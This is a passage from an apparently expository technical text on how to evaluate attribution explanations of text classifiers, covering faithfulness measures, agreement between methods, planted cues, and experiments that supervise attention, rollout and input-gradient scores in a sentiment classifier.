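$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. High comprehensiveness is good, because deleting important words should lower the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is good, because the important words alone should preserve it. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better.)

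The two-word review used above to explain Shapley values illustrates both measures. The probability of "positive" was 0.8 with both "slow" and "superb", 0.9 with "superb" alone and 0.2 with "slow" alone. If a method selects "superb", comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Sufficiency is negative because removing "slow", which counted against the label, raises the probability of "positive". If the method selects "slow", comprehensiveness is −0.1 and sufficiency is 0.6, which are both poor scores.

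Attribution methods produce scores rather than sets of words, so researchers have to choose how many tokens to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, and report results for random scores as a reference. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies the same measures to larger models, using the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens as ranked by LIME and Kernel SHAP.

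The next table shows DeYoung and colleagues' results for one movie review classifier, BERT with an LSTM on top. The plausibility column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision.

| Attribution method | Plausibility (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
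| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matches the human rationales best, but LIME does best on both faithfulness measures despite barely beating random scores on plausibility. So an increase in plausibility after training doesn't imply an increase in faithfulness. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) questions whether human rationales themselves score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If they don't, a method can't do well on both plausibility and faithfulness metrics.

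The faithfulness measures can also contradict each other. In an invented example, a model gives the review "not dull, superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It gives 0.9 to "superb" alone, 0.8 to "not dull", and 0.5 to both "not" alone and "dull, superb". Keeping only "superb" leaves the probability unchanged, while keeping only "not" lowers it by 0.4, so "superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.4, while removing "superb" lowers it by 0.1, so "not" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict changes in output. They conclude that choosing a measure is not a neutral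 technical decision, and that the intended use of the explanation has to justify it.

These measures work best for comparing attribution methods on one model. Comparing a model before and after training is harder, because comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's confidence on the full text. If training lowers that confidence from 0.95 to 0.7, the highest possible score falls too, even if the attributions are as faithful as before. Ferreira and colleagues use normalised versions of the measures, dividing comprehensiveness by the drop in confidence from deleting the entire text. On their classifier trained without rationales, DecompX and ALTI scored best, which supports using them as non-guided checks.

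### Unnatural texts

Deleting words produces texts such as "slow start but a", which are absent from the classifier's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show why this matters using the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If each word's importance is measured by replacing it with a mask token, every measurement depends on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends mostly on the random initial weights and training settings, whereas people expect an importance score to depend on what the model learned.

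To address this, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text during training, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random, so that shortened texts resemble the training data. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. However, a study of explanation losses would need to add these copies when training classifiers both with and without the explanation loss, and its results might not hold for classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

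In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how much the scores can be inflated without better explanations. They trained a second BERT to recognise whether an input was a whole review, only the highlighted words, or only the remaining words. On whole reviews, their system returned the original classifier's output. When it detected that the highlighted words were missing, it set the probability of the predicted label to zero. In their illustration, a classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The detector reduces the second figure to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this prediction.

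On the Movie Reviews data, the average comprehensiveness of attention explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the F1 score stayed at 92.4 and the system gave the same predictions and explanations on whole reviews. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues built this behaviour on purpose, but a training objective that rewards comprehensiveness also rewards this behaviour, so a higher score after such training is weak evidence of better explanations.

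### What sufficiency measures

Researchers also compute sufficiency for human rationales, to estimate how informative the rationales are to a model. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested whether training on rationales helps most when the highlighted words alone are enough for the right prediction. It used six datasets and four models of 110 to 160 million parameters: BERT, ModernBERT, and two that read text only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo.

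Four of the datasets cover film reviews (SST), hate speech (HateXplain), sentence-pair inference (e-SNLI) and whether a sentence contains an argument (AURC-8). Kamp and colleagues made the other two from grammar and named-entity data. In one named-entity task, the model predicts whether a sentence mentions a person, and the rationale is the name. They trained each model three times on each of the 14 tasks, including variants.

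They compared sufficiency with two measures of how much a model can learn from rationales. One was how well a separately trained model could identify the rationale's tokens. The other was how much the classifier's F1 score changed when it was trained with an explanation loss on last-layer attention. Of the 14 tasks, the loss raised average F1 on eight with ModernBERT, on seven with Pythia, and on six each with BERT and GPT-Neo. The gains were consistent across runs for 83 per cent of those tasks with BERT, 43 per cent with Pythia, 25 per cent with ModernBERT and none with GPT-Neo. BERT improved most at finding arguments on topics absent from training, where F1 rose 14 per cent, from 0.69 to about 0.79.

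Sufficiency didn't predict these gains. Across datasets, its correlation with BERT's improvement was in the expected direction (−0.49) but, with six data points, far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models the correlation was weak or absent, and sufficiency was unrelated to how easily a model could identify the rationale.

Individual texts with high sufficiency values, where the highlighted words alone were not enough, tended to get more correct predictions, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. Using the classifiers trained with the attention loss, they compared the tenth of texts with the highest values to the tenth with the lowest. Accuracy was 62 points higher in the top group on the task where the loss had helped BERT most, and 15 points higher on the task where it had helped least. For GPT-Neo the gaps were 75 and 38 points, for Pythia 9 and 4, and for ModernBERT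 1 and −7.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the effect of the context around the rationale, not the strength of the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact". The formula supports this reading. If a model gives a label a probability of 0.5 on both the full text and the rationale alone, sufficiency is zero, a perfect score, even though the rationale is uninformative.

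The pattern in individual texts is weaker support than it looks, because it partly follows from how the value is calculated. Kamp and colleagues use the probability of the correct label, so in a two-class task the value can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, which means it predicts correctly. The value can fall below −0.5 only if the model predicts wrongly. They observed exactly these thresholds for BERT on the argument task.

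Kamp and colleagues' comparison of sufficiency before and after training bears more directly on explanation losses. After training with the attention loss, sufficiency moved further from zero or became more variable. It should have moved towards zero if the loss had taught BERT and Pythia to rely on the rationale alone. Replacing the context with mask tokens instead of deleting it gave similar values, so the choice between these two methods doesn't explain the results. With three runs per task and mostly default training settings, chance could have affected the results, as Kamp and colleagues acknowledge.

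### Agreement between methods

Another approach is to compare attribution methods with each other. If integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give similar scores, the argument goes, both are more credible. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

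Jukić and colleagues criticise this choice with an invented example, in which two methods score a seven-word sentence:

| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Method B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great". But they rank the other six words in opposite orders, so 15 of the 21 word pairs are in opposite order and 6 are in the same order. Kendall's tau is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43, which indicates disagreement. Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues prefer Pearson's r because tiny differences between unimportant words barely affect it.

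Similar cases occur with real models. For one film review in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), most of the methods tested on DistilBERT highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall's tau between methods was 0.01.

Pearson's r has the opposite weakness because one very large score can dominate it. If the 1.00 and the 0.80 belonged to a full stop instead of "great", r would still be 0.99, even though the methods would agree on none of the words.

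The two coefficients are also on different scales. On DistilBERT and SST-2, Jukić and colleagues found a tau of 0.31 and an r of 0.54 between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a variant of SHAP based on integrated gradients. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of about 0.36, so the difference in scale would account for most of that gap. Jukić and colleagues instead take the higher values of r as a sign that tau penalises minor differences too harshly. Agreement between less closely related methods was low on both measures, with a tau of 0.10 and an r of 0.20 for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

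Agreement between two attribution methods doesn't prove that either is faithful, whichever coefficient is used, so *Order in the Court* (2021) advises practitioners to stop evaluating methods this way. Two methods may agree because they compute attributions in similar ways. Deep SHAP, for example, is built on DeepLIFT, and in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* the two had a tau of 0.45 for DistilBERT on SST-2, compared with 0.05 for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

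Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its input words, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* argues that a ranking may capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour and several rankings may be valid. The second view fits the earlier example, in which integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently without either making an error.

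Agreement between attribution methods can still be evidence about the model. If a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, input x gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores, provided they use a baseline of zero. Jukić and colleagues found more agreement after training with penalties on hidden states, which may therefore mean that the model had become closer to a weighted sum. They concede that using agreement to judge faithfulness assumes that most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify, and recommend it only alongside other evidence.

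### Comparing scores before and after training

A more direct test is to apply one attribution method to two classifiers, one trained with the explanation loss and one without it, and correlate the scores on the same texts. A low correlation could mean that the explanation loss changed what the method detects, or it could come from a difference in random seeds. Even two classifiers trained in exactly the same way get different scores if their seeds differ, because the seed determines the order of the training texts and some of the initial weights.

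Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained 15 classifiers with the explanation loss and 15 without it. For every text and attribution method, they drew one classifier from each group and computed Kendall's tau between their attribution scores. They then did the same with pairs of classifiers trained without the loss. Suppose these second pairs have an average tau of 0.60. If the average for the first pairs is 0.59, the loss has had no visible effect on that method's scores, but if it is 0.30, the loss has changed the scores well beyond the variation between seeds.

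This comparison doesn't require rationales or deleting words, so it avoids the problems of both. But it shows only that scores moved, not whether they moved towards the rationales, so Ferreira and colleagues report it together with AUC. It can also miss a real change if seeds already cause large differences.

Other differences in training can also affect the result. Ferreira and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data) separately for each kind of classifier. The learning rate was 0.00003 for classifiers trained without the loss and 0.00002 for those trained jointly on last-layer attention. A drop in correlation could come partly from such differences. If the correlation doesn't drop, the conclusion is safer, because neither the loss nor the settings made a visible difference.

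### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a cue in the data, so that they know which tokens the classifier uses. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added two made-up tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts. In one version, the order of the two tokens determined the label, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies enlarged the training data by 20 per cent.

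They then checked that the classifiers had learned the cue. On test texts labelled according to the cue, BERT classifiers trained with it averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy, while those trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The classifiers trained with the cue must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution method should rank those tokens at the top. Bastings and colleagues measured this with precision at k, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the cue, and with the lowest position in the ranking that any cue token occupies. If a method ranks the two cue tokens first and fourth, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the lowest position is 4. Some popular methods did poorly even on simple cues, and results depended considerably on details such as the baseline chosen for integrated gradients.

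*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the reverse design, with texts in which no word or position is related to the label. If a method still consistently gives certain words or positions higher attributions, the difference can't reflect a pattern in the labels.

Planted cues can also test an explanation loss without any attributions. Ross and colleagues planted grey patches in digit images and measured accuracy on images with misleading patches to see whether the network still relied on them. Planted punctuation marks can serve the same purpose in text.

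For cues that occur naturally, *UNMASK* (2026) looks at texts that contain the cue but whose true label contradicts it. If a classifier associates "but" with positive reviews, it should mislabel negative reviews as positive more often when they contain "but" than when they don't. This comparison can mislead, because negative reviews with "but" may be milder. *UNMASK* uses it only to decide which cues to test further with altered texts.

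Planted cues provide a known answer for only a few tokens. As Jukić and colleagues point out, they give no information about the relative importance of the other words. A classifier that stops using a planted token may still rely on the word "but". A cue that always determines the label is also easier to learn than most natural patterns, so a method that finds it may still miss weaker cues.

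## Supervising the last layer's attention on movie reviews

Ferreira and colleagues used several of these measurements to test whether an explanation loss on last-layer attention makes a sentiment classifier rely more on the words in human rationales. They concluded that training made attention match the rationales more closely, but the classifier kept using much the same words as before. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but the scores of one non-guided method, ALTI, moved towards the rationales.

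### The experiment

The classifier is BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer encoder that is about the size of BERT and can process long texts. Ferreira and colleagues trained it on 6,920 sentences from SST-2. A heuristic algorithm from *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* derives the rationales for these sentences from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, not from words that people highlighted directly.

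The out-of-domain texts are much longer than the training sentences, and some aren't about films:

| Dataset | Subject | Texts | Average tokens | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 validation set | Films | 872 | 25 | Yes |
| Movies | Films | 399 | 786 | Yes |
| IMDb | Films | 5,000 | 288 | No |
| Amazon | Films and TV | 5,000 | 107 | No |
| Yelp | Businesses | 5,000 | 168 | No |
| Yelp-50 | Businesses | 50 | 84 | Yes |

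Only the Movies dataset came with rationales, and its reviews are too long for ALTI and DecompX, so the researchers created Yelp-50. They highlighted five short Yelp reviews by hand, gave them as examples to the language model Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), had it highlight 50 more, and corrected its mistakes.

The researchers trained 15 classifiers without an explanation loss and 15 with one, each from a different seed. The explanation loss was the absolute error between the rationale and the classification token's attention, with $\lambda=1$. They then scored every classifier with six attribution methods: last-layer attention, attention rollout, input x gradient, ALTI, and DecompX with and without the final classification layers. Two of these methods produce signed scores, but the researchers dropped the signs, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted label ranks as high as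 one that counts strongly for it.

### What changed and what didn't

The table gives the average AUC, in per cent, on the SST-2 validation set, so random scores would get 50. The last column shows results for models trained on the explanation loss alone, without sentiment labels.

| Attribution method | No explanation loss | Joint training | Constrained training | Explanation loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
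| Last-layer attention (guided) | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| Input x gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.2 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| DecompX with classification layers | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| DecompX without them | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 53.0 |

Joint training raised the AUC of attention by 43 points, but changed the AUC of input x gradient and both versions of DecompX by 0.3 points or less, well within the variation between seeds. Average precision rose from 39.8 to 76.7 per cent for attention, but barely changed for input x gradient (50.7 to 50.5) and DecompX with the classification layers (59.8 to 59.5).

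The starting AUC of 35.6 means that in an ordinary classifier, a highlighted token gets more attention than an unhighlighted one in only about 36 per cent of pairs. Reversing the ranking, so that the least attended token comes first, would give an AUC of 64.4. The classifier still had an F1 score of 94.4 on the SST-2 test set, so it is unlikely to be ignoring words like "superb". By the last layer, the hidden state at "a" or at the full stop can contain the sentiment of the whole sentence, and the classification token may collect it there. Attention in the same classifiers wasn't below chance on other datasets, with an AUC of 51.9 on Yelp-50 and 70.0 on Movies. The 43-point rise is so large partly because attention started below chance on these sentences.

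Ferreira and colleagues also computed AUC separately for each layer, for the methods that allow it. Guiding attention changed the AUC only in the top layer. The correlations between classifiers are consistent with this. Last-layer attention correlated less between a classifier trained with the loss and one trained without it than between two classifiers trained without it. For the other methods, the loss made no visible difference beyond the variation between seeds.

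Supervising attention more strongly didn't bring input x gradient or DecompX closer to the rationales. Joint training had left room for improvement, since it stopped at an explanation loss of 0.040 and the model could get as low as 0.030 when trained on that loss alone. Constrained training closed most of the gap, to 0.034, and raised the AUC of attention to 87.6, almost as high as in models trained only to match rationales. Input x gradient still gained less than a point, and both versions of DecompX fell by about a point.

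### Why ALTI moved

ALTI's AUC rose by 5.5 points with joint training and by 9.3 with constrained training. Its standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 to 3.6 points, so with 15 runs in each group the standard error of either difference is only about 1 point, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Ferreira and colleagues call the effect on non-guided methods "small or non-existent", which describes the other four better than ALTI.

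ALTI's and rollout's scores both depend partly on the guided attention weights, but rollout's did not change. The difference probably comes from how the two methods treat the residual connection.

Rollout assumes that each layer keeps half of a position's old vector. After the 11 layers below the top one, the share of a token that has stayed at its own position through residual connections alone is $0.5^{11}$, or 0.05 per cent. Under this assumption, the hidden states that enter the last layer are blends of many tokens and tend to resemble each other, so moving last-layer attention from one position to another barely changes any input token's score. ALTI estimates the residual share from the actual vectors, and Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that attention has a relatively small influence in BERT compared with the residual connection. If each lower layer kept 90 per cent, 31 per cent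 would remain after all 11. Moving last-layer attention to "superb" would then noticeably raise ALTI's score for "superb", even if nothing below the top layer had changed.

Rollout is good at detecting changes in the lower layers' attention but poor at detecting changes in the last layer's. Its stable scores agree with the layer-by-layer result, but they provide little evidence about whether the classifier uses the top layer differently.

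ALTI's AUC can rise without any change in what determines the label. The clearest examples are the models in the table's last column, which never saw a sentiment label. Their classification layers received no training because attention weights don't depend on those layers. Yet ALTI's AUC was 78.2 on these models, higher than on any of the sentiment classifiers trained with attention guidance. ALTI measures what enters the classification token's final vector but leaves out the classifier, which Ferrando and colleagues list as a limitation.

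The missing classifier can't be the whole explanation, because DecompX without the classification layers also measures what enters that vector, and it didn't rise. The remaining differences are that ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks and reduces the influence of one position on another to a single number in each layer. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the assumption behind this reduction, shared by other rollout-based methods, that each token's vector is a linear combination of the vectors in the layer below.

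An invented example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the hidden state at "superb" consists of 60 per cent "superb" and 40 per cent "slow", and the last layer attends only to that position. ALTI passes on these proportions and gives "superb" the larger score. But the last layer's value matrix might extract only the part that came from "slow". DecompX keeps the two parts as separate vectors, so it would assign the larger score to "slow". Attention can therefore move to highlighted positions and still collect information about other words, as in toy model B above.

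There is some reason to trust DecompX more when the two disagree. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens of SST-2 sentences and measured how far BERT's confidence in its prediction fell. The average drop was 0.627 with DecompX's ranking, 0.416 with ALTI's and 0.310 with input x gradient's. However, DecompX also uses an approximation. In the feed-forward networks, it replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin whose slope gives the correct output for the actual input. These tests also used classifiers trained without an explanation loss, as did Ferreira and colleagues' deletion tests, so nobody has checked whether DecompX is still the more faithful method after attention guidance.

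ALTI's rise may therefore reflect a real but modest change in what the top layer passes on. ALTI's average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, rose by 2.9 points with joint training. On Yelp-50, its AUC rose by 1.2 points, from 66.2 to 67.4. The correlations between classifiers could also fail to reveal a shift of this size if changing the seed causes much larger differences.

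### Accuracy on other kinds of review

Earlier studies had found that explanation losses help on out-of-domain data, and researchers attributed this to greater reliance on the highlighted words. The average F1 scores of the 15 classifiers in each group at first seem to agree:

| Dataset | No explanation loss | Joint training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 validation set | 93.0 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
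| Movies | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 90.7 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.1 | 83.4 |

Joint training has the highest average on every dataset, but its largest gain, on Movies, is very uncertain. The classifiers trained without the loss had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on Movies, so their average alone has a standard error of 1.1 points. Yelp is the only one of the four out-of-domain datasets where the gain is more than twice its standard error.

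Ferreira and colleagues plotted the individual runs and saw that a few poor ones caused much of the difference. If two of 15 classifiers score 15 points below the rest, the average falls by 2 points, which is about the size of the gain on Movies. Joint training seems to produce such failures less often. The standard deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.4 on Yelp, from 1.6 to 1.1 on IMDb and from 0.9 to 0.6 on Amazon. Joint training would therefore give someone who trains a single classifier some protection against a bad seed, but a typical run would probably improve by less than 2 points on reviews like those in Movies.

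The jointly trained classifiers used a lower learning rate than those trained without the loss, which can itself make training steadier. The constrained runs partly control for this because they used the same lower rate and number of epochs. Their scores varied more than those of the ordinary classifiers on all four out-of-domain datasets, with a standard deviation of 4.8 on Movies. The learning rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain why joint training had fewer bad runs.

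Greater reliance on the highlighted words is also a poor explanation of the gains. Constrained training matched the rationales better than joint training but lost the improvement on Movies, IMDb and Amazon. On Movies, where F1 rose most, joint training raised the AUC of attention only from 70.0 to 74.6, and input x gradient stayed at 58.1. Constrained training lowered the AUC of attention there to 68.8, so what the model learned from highlights in 25-token sentences did not carry over to reviews 30 times as long. On Yelp-50, the AUC of attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7 with joint training and to 76.0 with constrained training, but input x gradient and DecompX again barely changed.

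Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual classifiers, neither F1 nor plausibility on the SST-2 validation set predicted out-of-domain performance. Plausibility on the out-of-domain reviews didn't predict it either. An explanation loss may help simply because it restrains training, in which case loss terms with no information about the right words could help too. Experiments with randomly chosen highlights test this.

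### Has the classifier really kept its old habits?

Ferreira and colleagues suggest two ways the model could satisfy the loss without relying more on the highlighted words. It could rescale the vectors that attention multiplies, to compensate for the new weights, or it could shift its use of other words to a lower layer. The layer-by-layer result makes a large shift to a lower layer less likely, since the lower layers looked much the same after training.

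A simpler possibility, which they did not test, is that the last layer's attention is largely redundant. The residual connection carries the classification token's vector from layer 11 past that attention, and the vector may already contain most of what the model needs to choose a label. Training could then point the attention at any words with little loss of accuracy and without needing to change the lower layers. Replacing the last layer's attention in a trained classifier with equal weights on all tokens would test this. If the attention is redundant, the predictions should hardly change.

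However, when Ferreira and colleagues raised $\lambda$ in steps from 0 to 100, the cross-entropy rose as the explanation loss fell to its lowest attainable value. They suggest that the rationales may leave out words that help to predict the label, or that supervised attention may force the model to collect information in the top layer when another arrangement would work better. The first explanation would mean that the loss does restrict which words the classifier can use. The rise in cross-entropy isn't enough to show this, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident the model is. The classifiers trained with the constraint had slightly higher F1 on SST-2 than the ordinary ones.

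The evidence from input x gradient is weaker than it looks. Its AUC was 50.7 before any guidance, no better than random scores, although the classifiers labelled most sentences correctly. Either the classifiers relied heavily on words outside the rationales, or the method's scores were too noisy to show what they relied on. If the scores were too noisy, an unchanged AUC after training proves little. But the AUCs of input x gradient and DecompX both rose when the researchers held an explanation loss on rollout to a strict limit, so both methods can detect a change in this model. This makes their stability under attention guidance more convincing.

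All of this evidence still comes from attributions, which don't directly measure what the classifiers rely on. Human rationales alone can't show what a model relies on either, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). A direct test could delete the highlighted words and check whether classifiers trained with the loss lose more confidence than those trained without it. Another could plant a cue outside the rationales and check whether guidance stops the classifier from following it. Ferreira and colleagues ran neither test on their attention-guided classifiers.

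They also used only one pre-trained model and one task. They consider it unlikely that other tasks would behave differently, because the problem lies in the method itself. They have shown that a model can satisfy a loss on last-layer attention without changing its behaviour, but not how often this happens. When Stacey and colleagues supervised individual heads of BERT on sentence pairs, attention in the layer below shifted considerably, unlike in the BigBird classifiers. Sentiment in short film reviews may also be unusually easy to classify before the last layer, since a word or two often determines the label.

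## Supervising attention rollout and input gradients

A loss on last-layer attention sets no target for the layers below, so Ferreira and colleagues also guided two global methods, attention rollout and input x gradient, using the same classifier and training sentences. Joint training with $\lambda=1$ barely changed even the scores of the method being guided. On the SST-2 validation set, guidance raised the AUC of rollout from 27.9 to 28.7 per cent and that of input x gradient from 50.7 to 53.8 per cent. When the researchers strictly limited the explanation loss instead, the scores of all six attribution methods moved closer to the rationales, but the classifiers became less accurate.

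### Why joint training had little effect

The explanation losses on the validation set show how far each kind of training got:

| Guided method | Joint training | Constrained training | Explanation loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Attention rollout | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Input x gradient | 0.432 | 0.358 | 0.349 |

The model can match the rationales under rollout, since training on the explanation loss alone brought that loss down to 0.032. Joint training stopped at 0.064. One reason is that, with $\lambda=1$, halving the explanation loss from there improves the combined objective by only 0.032. If this reduced the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.92, the cross-entropy would rise by the same amount and cancel the benefit.

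An equally small reward was enough to change last-layer attention, which the model can rearrange with little effect on its predictions. Rollout combines the attention of all 12 layers, so its scores change substantially only if many layers change. The comparison is also slightly biased against rollout, because only the loss on last-layer attention included the multiplication by 100 and the softmax. On a 25-token sentence with evenly spread attention, these operations make the loss about four times as sensitive to a change in one weight.

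For input x gradient, joint training left a loss of 0.432, which is 0.083 above the minimum of 0.349. That gap is large because most of the loss is impossible to remove. The target is 1 for every highlighted token, but the squares of the scores must sum to one. In a 25-token sentence with nine highlighted tokens, the best possible scores are 1/3 for each highlighted token and zero for the rest, which gives a loss of 0.24. Equal scores for all 25 tokens give 0.42, so the best scores reduce the loss by only 0.18.

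In the sweep of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, a large enough weight also brought the explanation loss for rollout down to about its minimum, but rollout needed larger weights than attention, and cross-entropy rose more. Input x gradient showed a similar trade-off. Ferreira and colleagues did not find that lowering the explanation loss also lowered cross-entropy. Both losses might have fallen together, at least at first, if the classifiers had been making mistakes because they overlooked highlighted words.

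Choosing $\lambda$ by cross-entropy, as the researchers did, therefore left the global methods almost unchanged.

### What a strict limit changed

Constrained training removed most of the gap between joint training and the minimum. The next table gives the resulting AUC, in per cent, on the SST-2 validation set.

| Attribution method | No explanation loss | Guiding rollout | Guiding input x gradient |
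|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
| Input x gradient | 50.7 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX with classification layers | 58.5 | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| DecompX without them | 57.5 | 81.3 | 64.8 |

Guiding rollout had a large effect on every method. ALTI works much like rollout, so some of this was predictable. The 17-point rise in input x gradient is better evidence, since that method doesn't use attention weights. The AUC also rose throughout the layers, not only at the top. Every method's scores differed from its scores on ordinary classifiers by more than a change of seed would explain.

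Although models trained only on the rollout loss never learned to classify, DecompX with the classification layers had an AUC of 77.1 on them and input x gradient had 72.9, against 52.0 and 53.2 after training only on the attention loss. Rollout guidance seems to restrict which words' information reaches the classification token, so anything the model computes from that token depends mainly on the highlighted words, even if the final layers are untrained.

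Guiding input x gradient had a much weaker effect on DecompX than guiding rollout did. With the classification layers included, the AUC rose by only 2.8 points, and average precision rose only from 59.8 to 60.4 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent when the researchers guided rollout. This is surprising, because a loss on gradients is in principle harder to satisfy without changing what the model computes.

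One possible explanation is that gradients are zero in flat regions, even when the input contributes to the output. For example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has zero gradient at $x=2$, but DecompX would treat it as a straight line from the origin with a slope of 0.5, and so would give the input credit. If training moved unhighlighted words into flat regions, input x gradient would give them no credit, even though the classifier would still use them and DecompX would still credit them. Ferreira and colleagues did not test this.

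The changes only partly carried over to other texts. On Yelp-50, the short business reviews, guiding rollout raised its AUC from 37.1 to 69.4, and the AUC of DecompX without the classification layers rose from 60.3 to 67.9. On the much longer reviews in Movies, rollout rose from 49.6 to 62.8, but input x gradient rose only from 58.1 to 59.3. The guided classifiers may not have relied much more on the highlighted words in Movies, so accuracy there is weak evidence about the effects of relying on them.

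### The cost in accuracy

The table shows average F1 over 15 classifiers per group.

| Dataset | No explanation loss | Rollout, joint | Gradient, joint | Rollout, constrained | Gradient, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 validation set | 93.0 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| SST-2 test set | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| Amazon | 83.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| Yelp | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
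| IMDb | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| Movies | 91.0 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

With the strict limit on rollout, F1 fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the four out-of-domain datasets. The fall on Movies is about the size of its standard error, but the other three are far too large to be chance. F1 fell further on the SST-2 test set, by 3.3 points, so the classifiers became somewhat worse at classifying sentiment in general. Ferreira and colleagues describe the out-of-domain results as a decline in robustness, but nothing suggests that the classifiers became worse at coping with new kinds of text.

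They may even have become steadier. The standard deviation between runs was lower than for ordinary classifiers on all four out-of-domain datasets, most clearly on IMDb, where it fell from 1.6 to 0.9 points. The learning rate can't explain this, because it was the same for both groups, as was the maximum number of epochs.

The strict limit on input x gradient reduced performance far more. On Movies, F1 fell to 75.8 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so some classifiers scored far below the average. These figures also exclude the many failed runs, because the researchers kept training models until 15 succeeded.

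F1 fell more on datasets with longer texts. It dropped by about 2 points on the SST-2 validation set (25 tokens on average), 4 on Amazon (107), 5 on Yelp (168), 8 on IMDb (288) and 15 on Movies (786). On Yelp-50, whose reviews average 84 tokens, it rose from 93.7 to 94.5, although with only 50 reviews each mistake changes the score by about 2 points. What the model learned to satisfy the gradient loss on short sentences apparently failed on long reviews. The datasets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause.

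### Do highlighted words explain the out-of-domain gains?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on highlighted words does not seem to cause the out-of-domain improvements from explanation losses. They base this on three results. Joint training on attention improved average F1 without much sign that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words. Constrained training on rollout or gradients did increase that reliance, but F1 fell. Individual classifiers whose attributions matched the rationales better did not perform better out of domain.

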